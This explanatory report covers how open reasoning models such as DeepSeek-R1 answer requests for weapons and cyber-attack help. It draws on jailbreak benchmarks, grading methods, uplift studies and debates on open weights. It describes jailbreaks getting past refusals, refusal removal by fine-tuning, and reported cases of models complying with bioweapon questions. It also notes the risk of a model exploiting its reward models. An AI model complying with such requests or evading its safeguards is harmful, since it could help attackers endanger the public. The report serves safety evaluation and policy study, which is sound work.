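# How open reasoning models respond to requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks

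## What open reasoning models are and what counts as compliance

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It differed from most strong models of the time because it wrote out long reasoning before answering and because anyone could download it. In the months after the release, testers claimed that it answered requests for weapons information and malicious code that rival models refused. Later open reasoning models include Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's own V4.

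How much a model's answers to dangerous requests matter depends on what counts as an answer. A model can respond without giving any useful information, or it can give information that looks useful but is false. Most of the disagreement about these models is over distinctions like these.

### Open weights and chains of thought

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, alter it and pass copies on, and the developer cannot recall it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where users send text in and receive text back. "Open-weight" is a more exact term than "open-source". DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights and training procedure but not its training data, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović,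 Patel and colleagues, 2025).

A reasoning model is trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Marjanović and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary model, on a simple mathematics problem. GPT-4o followed a single approach and never checked the result, while DeepSeek-R1 tried several approaches, checked them and ended with a summary. OpenAI's earlier o1 model worked in a similar way, but OpenAI hid its chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 was the first highly capable model to show them to users.

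The behaviour comes from what DeepSeek chose to reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that earned rewards for correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems and for setting out its working in the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. During training, the model's responses grew longer and its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 by going back to the same base model and training it again, partly on reasoning that earlier versions had produced.

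For harmful requests, the chain of thought is a second place where dangerous content can appear. HarmBench is a public set of such requests, and DeepSeek scored its model on it by the share of safe responses. Without any outside filter, R1 scored 58.0% with the chain of thought hidden and 35.0% with it shown. (Not all of this concerns weapons. DeepSeek traced R1's weak showing on HarmBench to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.)

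### How a model learns to refuse

A refusal is a response that declines to give the help a request asks for. Developers have to train models to refuse. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines, and used them to train a reward model that scores the safety of new responses. It trained a second reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to score helpfulness. In the last stage of training, R1 wrote responses, the reward models scored them, and DeepSeek adjusted R1's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The safety score covered both the chain of thought and the final answer, while the helpfulness score covered only the final answer. DeepSeek used these two rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer training with them could teach a model to exploit the reward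 models.

Training gives the model a tendency to refuse, which is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry and grammar. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 100 times each with identical wording. On a single try, none of the 50 produced a response that their grader accepted as specific and convincing. Over 100 tries, half of them produced at least one. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject, so the true share may be lower. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

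Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its tendency to refuse. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges in its safety statement that further fine-tuning (additional training on new examples) could compromise the protections of a public model.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Refusal behaviour that a developer trains into a model is a model-level safeguard, and anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a provider runs around a model on its own servers. On DeepSeek's hosted service, for example, software checks each user message against a list of sensitive terms and passes flagged conversations to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether to withdraw the response. People who download R1 do not get these checks. They could build their own filter, as DeepSeek recommends businesses do, but somebody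 who wants help with an attack has no reason to.

DeepSeek measured how much the outer layer contributes. It wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and gave them to R1, first as written and then randomly combined with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. GPT-4o graded the responses.

| DeepSeek-R1's responses | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
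|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, model alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| Unsafe, with the hosted service's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Refused, model alone | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Refused, with the hosted service's filter | 27.3% | 87.3% |

These are the developer's own figures, and the questions cover discrimination and family ethics as well as crime, so 25.2% is not a rate for weapons requests. When asked plain questions, the model alone gave unsafe responses about 25% of the time and refused about 6% of the time. In the remaining responses, roughly 69%, it engaged with the question in a way the grader considered safe. A low refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model gives harmful help.

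The gap between the rows is the more telling part. With jailbreaks, nearly all of the hosted service's resistance came from outside the weights.

Comparisons with closed models have the same problem. On the jailbreak test, DeepSeek recorded 26.2% unsafe responses for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.1% for OpenAI's o1, and those figures include whatever filters the two companies run. Comparing the bare model's 85.9% with o1's 12.1% therefore shows what a user can obtain from each, but not whose refusal training is better. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes the user's perspective. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the safeguards of American models as the general public gets them, including filters, and ran the open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6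 with no added filters, as a person hosting them would. It treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompting, and people can also remove the refusals from open weights.

### Three ways to pose a harmful request

Testers put the same kind of harmful request to a model in three ways, and the results can differ a great deal.

A direct request states its harmful aim plainly and doesn't try to get round a refusal. CAISI's cyber test consists of 30 such requests, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The purpose is explicit because much security work is dual-use. A tester hired by a company to break into its network needs the same techniques as a criminal, so refusing a request that didn't state its purpose might be a mistake.

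A jailbreak surrounds the same request with wording meant to prevent a refusal, so the compliance rate depends on how hard the tester tries. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model, which tends to give a higher rate than pairing jailbreaks with questions at random, as DeepSeek did.

An agentic task gives the model tools, such as a command line, and lets it act over many steps. CAISI set ten such tasks, in which the model had to build a working exploit for a known software flaw within 300 messages, with no overtly malicious framing. GLM-5.2 refused most of the direct cyber requests, with and without a jailbreak, but none of the agentic tasks. A single refusal rate for "cyber" would have hidden this difference. The result suggests that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how a request is framed. Whether a model should refuse such tasks is disputed,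 because software defenders do the same work.

### Did it answer, and was the answer any good?

Compliance means giving the help that a harmful request asks for, whether or not the help is correct. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that end in compliance. Testers and reporters use this rate as the answer to four different questions: whether the model answered, whether the answer was detailed, whether it was correct, and whether it made the person more able to cause harm.

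Whether the model answered is the easiest test of compliance to apply and the easiest to get wrong. The crudest method searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts any response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues applied it, along with two other graders, to eight kinds of jailbreak on three open-weight models. By the phrase search, one kind succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). The rate was 62.7% by a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and 2.7% by a language model that scored responses for specific and convincing content. When they read 50 responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping. The language model was not always stricter than the classifier: another jailbreak had a success rate of 37.3% by the language model and zero by the classifier.

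That language model followed the rules of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a scoring method built to catch hollow successes of this sort. The grader decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A response with 3 on both scales lands exactly on 0.5 and fails; a 4 and a 3 give 0.625 and pass. Under the same rules a response with no specific help counts as a refusal, however willing its tone, and outside creative writing a warning does not lower the score. The second rule matters for hedged compliance, where a response warns the user or appears to refuse, then supplies the content anyway. A phrase search may file such a response under refusals.

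A rating of "convincing" records the grader's impression, so detailed, fluent instructions that contain a fatal error can score as well as correct ones. CAISI says its own biology test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy". To check whether an answer is correct, a tester needs a subject expert or a way to try the answer out, and trying it out is much easier for computer code than for biology.

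A correct, detailed answer may not help someone who already has the same material in a textbook. Answers to questions that no model would refuse, such as those about ordinary laboratory technique, might help a would-be attacker more than answers to the alarming questions that testers collect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research has focused too much on whether a model ever produces dangerous content and too little on whether it increases the harm its users can do.

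### Uplift

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with the model than with the other sources they could use. If p₁ is the probability of success with the model and p₀ is the probability without it, uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀.

Readers need both the ratio and the difference between success rates with and without a model, because the two measures can rank groups differently. Suppose 2 in 100 novices could complete a task with a search engine and textbooks, and 6 in 100 could do it with a model as well. The ratio is 3 and the difference is 4 percentage points. If the model raised success among trained specialists from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100, the ratio would be only 1.5, but the difference would be 20 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states and well-funded groups, whose relative uplift may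 be small because they start from a high base, while even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, with 1.0 meaning no uplift, because it allows comparison across tasks with different scales. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses a ratio, the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. The ratio is hard to interpret when the baseline is close to zero. If nobody succeeds unaided, it is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. When each group has only a handful of successes, the ratio is very uncertain. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), success rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6%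 without gave a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Some studies instead report a ratio of odds, which comes out larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a rise in novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% as "4.16×", with an odds-ratio interval beside it, although 17 divided by 5 is 3.4.

Both forms need a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three: people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with those tools and the model, and the model alone. The model-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on its output. In practice, organisations use the term "uplift" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI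 Safety Institute reserves it for harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over another, with no human involved. The definition of success varies too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that it should follow from an explicit description of the attacker, and recommends measuring at several points along a procedure rather than only recording whether people finished.

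A model can comply with every harmful request and still provide no uplift. Suppose a model answers all 100 harmful requests in a test, in detail and without a warning, so its attack success rate is 100%. If 200 novices use the model, another 200 use search engines and textbooks, and 10 in each group complete the task, the difference between the groups is zero and the ratio is 1. The model's answers may have repeated what the books already contained, or they may have been wrong, or the novices may have lacked equipment and hands-on skill, which no text supplies. Conversely, a model that refuses nine requests in ten could still give real uplift to someone who keeps asking, if the tenth answer contains the one thing they could not find elsewhere.

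## Three views of what compliance shows

People who agree that a model answered a dangerous request can still disagree about what follows from it, and three views are common. On the failure view, compliance is a serious fault in itself. On the marginal-risk view, compliance shows little until somebody demonstrates that the model adds to what people could already do. On the capability view, refusals in a downloadable model matter little because people can remove them, so the focus should be on how much the model can do. Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made remarks that support two of them.

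### Compliance as a failure in itself

Nobody who holds the failure view has to claim that a single answer makes an attack possible. Put as strongly as possible, their case runs like this:

1. Some of the people who ask a model for help with an attack intend to carry it out.
2. Help can make an attack more likely without amounting to a complete plan, and small amounts of help add up.
3. A refusal keeps that help from at least some of these people.
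4. A developer cannot correct a weakness in copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Developers who publish a model that gives such help therefore create a danger they cannot later remove, so they should find and fix the weakness before release.

*Security Stress Test* (2026) also emphasises the risk from downloaded copies. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but complied when they used a jailbreak already shared online for an earlier DeepSeek model. The company behind a closed model could block such a jailbreak for all its users at once, but they argue that with published weights, a known jailbreak allows "widespread misuse indefinitely". They ran their tests through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could still add a filter, so the argument about permanence applies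 only to copies that people run themselves.

Some counter-terrorism practitioners argue that small amounts of help from a model can add up, even if a determined person could have found the same information with a search engine. They say that people who raise the search engine objection are thinking of a single disclosure that would enable someone to build a weapon. A person who is radicalising alone might instead get a correction to a mistaken idea, an answer to a doubt, or the feeling that somebody takes the plan seriously. These might matter over a long exchange, and a test that grades one answer to one question would miss them.

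That is plausible but hard to check, because it concerns months of conversation with people researchers rarely get to study. In a study of Islamic State and AI for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Broekaert and Clarke give a more cautious version. They find that AI only moderately raises the severity of the more likely scenarios, such as propaganda and operational planning, although small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

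The premise about refusals is the weakest of the four. If anyone can remove a model's refusals, it isn't clear what good they do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. This is a partial answer, since on this account refusals stop casual users and delay some of the others.

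*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM-5.2's developer Z.ai, points out that low-skilled users do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. A skilled team can remove them once and publish the altered copy for others to download. Those users still need to learn that the copy exists and find a way to run it. Tse and colleagues say that the largest models require a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Someone without those resources would probably use a hosted service, where the provider can run filters.

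People who hold the failure view also have to assume that refusal changes what the user does next. If most people who meet a refusal get the same help from another model within a few minutes, refusal protects few people. Evidence of such substitution should weaken the view, as should a long trial in which people with a compliant model got no further than people whose model refused. A finding that compliant answers are usually wrong would weaken it less, because wrong answers can still encourage a user.

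### Marginal risk

The marginal-risk view takes its name from an idea that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk is how much a model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, web search and other existing technology already create. It is broader than uplift, which concerns one person's chance of success.

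A simple formula shows the difference. If N people attempt some kind of attack in a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does harm H, then the expected harm is N × p × H. The marginal risk of releasing a model is

N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀,

where 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. Uplift is the change in p. A model could also raise N by making an attack look feasible to more people, or raise H by improving the plan. Defenders can use the model too, which may lower p.

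Kapoor and colleagues do not use an equation. They set out six steps for anyone who claims that open models are dangerous:

- name the threat, the attackers and their resources;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the existing defences;
- give evidence of what open models add;
- consider how easily defenders could respond;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded that the six studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. This also helps explain why the debate had been so heated. One group of researchers could correctly observe that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another could correctly observe that the information was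 already on the internet.

The argument that compliance shows little can be stated in three premises:

1. Releasing a model makes society less safe only if it adds to the harm that people could already do.
2. An answer to a harmful request does not establish this, since the answer may be public knowledge, or wrong, or useless without materials and practical skill.
3. Studies that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet find little or no difference.

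Therefore compliance is weak evidence of danger, and it is a poor reason to restrict models that bring real benefits.

The last premise is a claim about the evidence at a particular time. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made it for biology at the end of 2024, when the few studies with an internet comparison had found no clear increase. They add that an attacker who has the information must still obtain materials, produce a live agent, grow and test it, and release it. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and warn that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as dismissing the risk.

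The argument about the chain doesn't show that marginal risk is low. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information and a 1% chance of getting through all the later stages. The overall chance is 0.5%, and a model that always supplies the right information raises it to 1%. An attack is still unlikely, as Peppin and colleagues say, but it is twice as likely as before. That would hardly matter for a minor crime, but for an engineered pandemic, an extra half a percentage point on each attempt could be the largest item in the risk calculation. The chain is still a reason for researchers to study every stage and to weigh the size of the harm.

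The sceptical case on terrorism rests on history. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, accept that models comply with terrorists' requests and that terrorists use them, but argue that the result so far is "efficiency gains rather than novel capabilities". They say terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, which is why knives and vehicles have mattered more than advanced weapons. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious operational capability.

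Glazzard and colleagues also describe the harm of overestimating a threat. Governments that devote money and attention to a hypothetical threat have less for actual ones, and public alarm can lead to bad decisions. One of their examples is the fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction, which was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Another is cyberterrorism, which President Obama warned of in 2009. Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist group.

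There is a good reply to the historical argument. Terrorists are supposed to look for tools that are adaptable, have many uses, are hard for the authorities to monitor and are cheap. Open-weight models without refusals, running on private hardware, have the first three qualities, and the smaller ones are also cheap. This doesn't show that terrorists will use such models in attacks, but it does mean that they might, even if they prefer simple tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, expects the overall effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Sceptics can cite this because the change would not be revolutionary, though people who hold the failure view can reply that the effects would still add up.

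#### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with, and the comparison changes whenever somebody releases another model. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5% over whatever was available before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than it was originally (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and proposes fixing a tolerable level of risk in advance and measuring every release against it. Tse and colleagues also accept the problem and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend.

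The marginal-risk view also depends on evidence of harm arriving in time to act on it. With a closed model, waiting is fairly low-risk because the provider can restrict access when trouble appears. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that releasing weights is irreversible, so for an open model the evidence may arrive after the only useful decision, whether to release it, has been made. They also acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of risk and has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks.

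In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They said this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Either assumption could fail as open models become more capable, and the judgement would then have to change.

They found a considerable marginal risk in another kind of misuse, the use of open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. There were real victims, people with no expertise could make images of specific individuals more easily than before, and the plausible defences looked weak. Similar evidence about weapons or cyberattacks would meet the same standard. In biology few people would want to wait for real victims, so the evidence has to come from experiments, which Peppin and colleagues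 say should have clear controls and realistic conditions. Glazzard and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown a workable path from a model's answer to a previously unknown method of attack. A documented case would count against their view.

### Capability as the thing to watch

The capability view begins from a fact that nearly everyone accepts, which is that people can alter a model once they have its weights:

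1. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can remove a model's refusals without losing much of its ability.
2. Only one group needs to do this, because it can share the result.
3. Capable attackers will therefore have access to whatever the weights can do, and a refusal rate describes only the unaltered model.

Therefore the right measure of an open model's danger is the most harmful thing it can do when it does not refuse.

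CAISI writes that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are. Its method for testing GLM-5.2 partly fits the capability view. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, and it tested refusals separately. But it left each model's trained refusals in place, so its capability scores may be too low for any model that declined part of a task.

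OpenAI went further with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. It trained a copy that almost never refused, then continued training it to see how much harm it could do in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI reports that the copy could keep its scores on general benchmarks, which gives some support to the premise that removing refusals takes away little ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation for this, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

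Amodei put this view most briefly in a February 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk: "The most important thing is how powerful a model is." He added that a weak model is no concern whether its weights are open or closed. The interviewer had asked when governments would become uneasy about open releases, and Amodei's immediate worry was that China might obtain a powerful model through theft or publication. He was not discussing refusals, but the same reasoning applies to them.

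Later in the interview Amodei made a different complaint. He said that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information about biological weapons, which is the sort of fault that people who hold the failure view care about. He then said that he did not think current models were literally dangerous in this way, but that they might be "later this year, perhaps next year". The two remarks are compatible if missing refusals are a sign of how a developer will behave when its models become dangerous. (Anthropic sells closed models that compete with DeepSeek's.)

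Tse and colleagues turn the capability view into a procedure that also draws on the other two views. They want developers to judge open weights by "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible", meaning what a well-resourced group could get the model to do after further training. They also consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer has less control after release. They compare each model with existing tools as well, but cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of why that comparison is not enough to judge the risk on the day of release. R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks, its reasoning made misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning could weaken its protections further.

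They prefer a gradual release in uncertain cases. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can stop a release like this at any stage before publishing the weights.

#### Objections to the capability view

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, through the fine-tuning service that the company sold to customers. Restricting open weights would not prevent this. However, the provider of a fine-tuning service can inspect what customers submit and close their accounts, which the publisher of a downloaded model cannot do. The objection therefore narrows the difference between open and closed models but does not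 remove it.

A more serious challenge is that some safeguards may survive attempts to remove them. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's initial training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues claim that such filtering produces safeguards that resist tampering, and Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences currently available. If this holds for the most capable models, attackers can no longer recover everything by removing refusals. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds through a search tool. Filtering is also probably better suited to biology than to cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is largely ordinary programming ability.

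People who hold the capability view must also assume that attackers will remove refusals or find a copy from which someone else has removed them. If investigators found that most misuse involves unmodified models, refusal rates would matter much more. A high score on a capability test, like a compliant answer, does not show that a person can do more harm with the model than without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves both matters open, describing it as unclear how well safeguards for open weights will work and how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

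### Where the views part

The three views differ less than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues accept that users can train away a model's safety behaviour. Struppek and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept its abilities under a jailbreak, which would be pointless if it mattered only whether the model answered. CAISI publishes refusal rates even though it thinks people can get round the refusals.

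What remains is partly a dispute about the burden of proof. People who hold the failure view want a developer to show that a model is safe before an irreversible step. Peppin and colleagues, who quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, put the burden on those who predict harm. No experiment can settle that. Several questions of fact can still move people from one view towards another:

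1. Did DeepSeek-R1 answer weapons questions that rival models refused? This matters most on the failure view. If the rivals complied as often under the same conditions, the criticism would apply to the whole industry and not to DeepSeek in particular.
2. Do later open models still comply? A fall in compliance would show that developers can do better. On the capability view it would say little about what a determined attacker can obtain.
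3. Is the weapons information correct, and does it go beyond public sources? On the marginal-risk view, compliance starts to count as evidence only if the answer to both parts is yes.
4. Does the help let a novice do more in a laboratory? A clear yes would meet one of the sceptics' main demands in biology. A clear no would count against the capability view as well, if the models in the trial scored highly on biology tests.
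5. Does malicious code written by DeepSeek-R1 work? On the marginal-risk view, working code would count only if it did more than the tools that attackers already have.
6. Can open models carry out attacks? This is the central question on the capability view, and it also bears on the assumption by Kapoor and colleagues that attack and defence would stay roughly in balance.
7. Do criminals and state hackers use open reasoning models? If they use them as released, refusals matter. If they use altered copies, the capability view gains support. If they hardly use them at all, the sceptics have the better of the argument for now, although misuse that takes place on private hardware is difficult to count.

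## Whether DeepSeek-R1 answered weapons questions that rival models refused

Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, a rival developer, two security companies and a newspaper had each reported that the model gave dangerous help more readily than its American competitors. Some asked plain questions, others used jailbreaks, and only some published numbers. To show that R1 answered what its rivals refused, a tester has to ask every model the same questions and count the results. Anthropic and a group of academic researchers later published such counts. Both found that R1 answered dangerous questions about chemistry and biology more often than its rivals, although the gap was narrower than the early claims suggested.

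### What Anthropic reported

Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks" and "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". He was describing its results in Anthropic's national security tests, which measure whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks.

Amodei's remark combines two separate findings. Whether a model can produce information that is hard to find depends on its knowledge, while "no blocks" refers to whether it refuses. A model with a mediocre grasp of biology could answer every question without providing any hard-to-find information. Amodei did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked or how often other models refused them, and he published no data. When he said that models were not yet dangerous but soon might be, he was referring to AI models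 in general, not DeepSeek's.

He also did not say which DeepSeek model he meant, which matters because V3 and R1 respond very differently to questions about chemical and biological weapons. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary chat model, in December 2024 and R1, which it built from the same base, a month later.

In a March 2025 filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for comments on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 "complied with answering most biological weaponization questions", even when their wording made malicious intent clear. This is a weaker claim than saying R1 had no blocks whatsoever. Anthropic added that DeepSeek did not itself demonstrate direct capabilities relevant to national security. It also said that its own new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological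 weapons development.

In June 2025 Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's systems carried the same risks as American ones without the measures that American companies use to reduce them. He answered further questions from committee members in September. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) reports that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation to its own Claude 4 models and to R1-0528, an updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. Subject-matter experts had rated all 24 questions as "concerning".

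| Model | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 of 24 | 20 (83%) |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 of 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Another Claude 4 model | 12 of 24 | 12 (50%) |

The gap is probably not an accident of a small sample. If R1-0528 and a Claude 4 model had the same underlying tendency to refuse, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, puts the chance of a gap this large at about 1.5% for the first Claude model and 3% for the second. (The calculation treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, although both models got the same questions.)

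The more notable result is that Claude models refused only about half of the questions in Anthropic's own test. Representative Haley Stevens, who put the question to Clark, had summarised his earlier testimony as saying that American models such as Claude consistently refuse these requests. There may be good reasons for the lower rate, since an expert can find a question concerning even though vaccine researchers ask it every week. Clark does not say whether the 24 questions stated a harmful purpose, or whether the Claude figures include the filters that Anthropic runs around its models.

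The 20 answers from R1-0528 weren't necessarily unsafe, because a model can give a safe reply without refusing. The original R1 usually gave safe replies when DeepSeek tested it with plain questions.

Clark says only that the original R1 "rarely refused" questions on dangerous national security subjects, compared with American models. He reports that the two versions performed about equally on Anthropic's biology tests, and that neither had capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

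Anthropic had an interest in the matter, because DeepSeek's models compete with Claude and Amodei was campaigning for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. In the ChinaTalk interview he argued that the United States should aim for a lead of about two years, so that American companies could spend perhaps six months of it making their systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry about unsafe Chinese systems as well as Chinese dominance. A Chinese model without safeguards is a useful example for that argument. In its March filing, Anthropic asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for that market, and Clark made the same complaint in his answers. OpenAI had as much to gain, but according to The Decoder, it instead emphasised Chinese state control of DeepSeek and the handling of user data in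 its own response to the White House.

Anthropic's interest in the matter is a reason to ask for its data, but doesn't show that its claim was false. Each time it gave details, Anthropic also conceded that DeepSeek's models were not yet dangerous. That concession didn't help its case, so the rest of its account is somewhat easier to believe. The larger problem is that the 24 questions are unpublished, so nobody outside Anthropic can check them.

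### An academic test of plain requests

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović et al.) tested R1 and three other open-weight models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The requests covered six categories and included no jailbreaks. The table gives the number of responses flagged as harmful by Llama-Guard, a Meta classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Chemical and biological (28 requests) | Cybercrime (40 requests) | All six categories (200 requests) |
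|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 (46.4%) | 17 (42.5%) | 60 (30.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 (3.6%) | 14 (35.0%) | 36 (18.0%) |
| Google's Gemma-2-9B | 1 (3.6%) | 0 (0.0%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 2 (7.1%) | 12 (30.0%) | 27 (13.5%) |

The counts are the whole numbers that fit the percentages Marjanović and colleagues published, and they add up correctly across all six categories for every model.

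The first category, "Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs", includes requests about illegal drugs such as methamphetamine, so R1's 46.4% failure rate is not specific to weapons. The percentage doesn't show how many of R1's 13 failures were about weapons.

#### How much 28 requests can show

Thirteen failures in 28 is a small number on which to base a percentage with a decimal point. If the 28 requests are a random sample of the chemical and biological requests that people might make, the true rate could be well above or below 46.4%. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval:

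(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that the method captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. With p = 13/28 = 0.464 and n = 28, this becomes

(0.464 + 0.069 ± 0.197) / 1.137,

which runs from 0.30 to 0.64. The test is therefore compatible with an R1 that gives harmful responses to under a third of such requests and with one that does so for nearly two thirds. To pin the rate down to within five percentage points either way, a tester would need about 380 requests.

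On this set, R1 was more willing than V3, Gemma and Llama to answer chemical and biological requests, although its exact rate and the size of the difference are uncertain. One failure in 28 gives a confidence interval of about 1% to 18%, and Llama's two failures give one of about 2% to 23%. Both intervals lie entirely below R1's.

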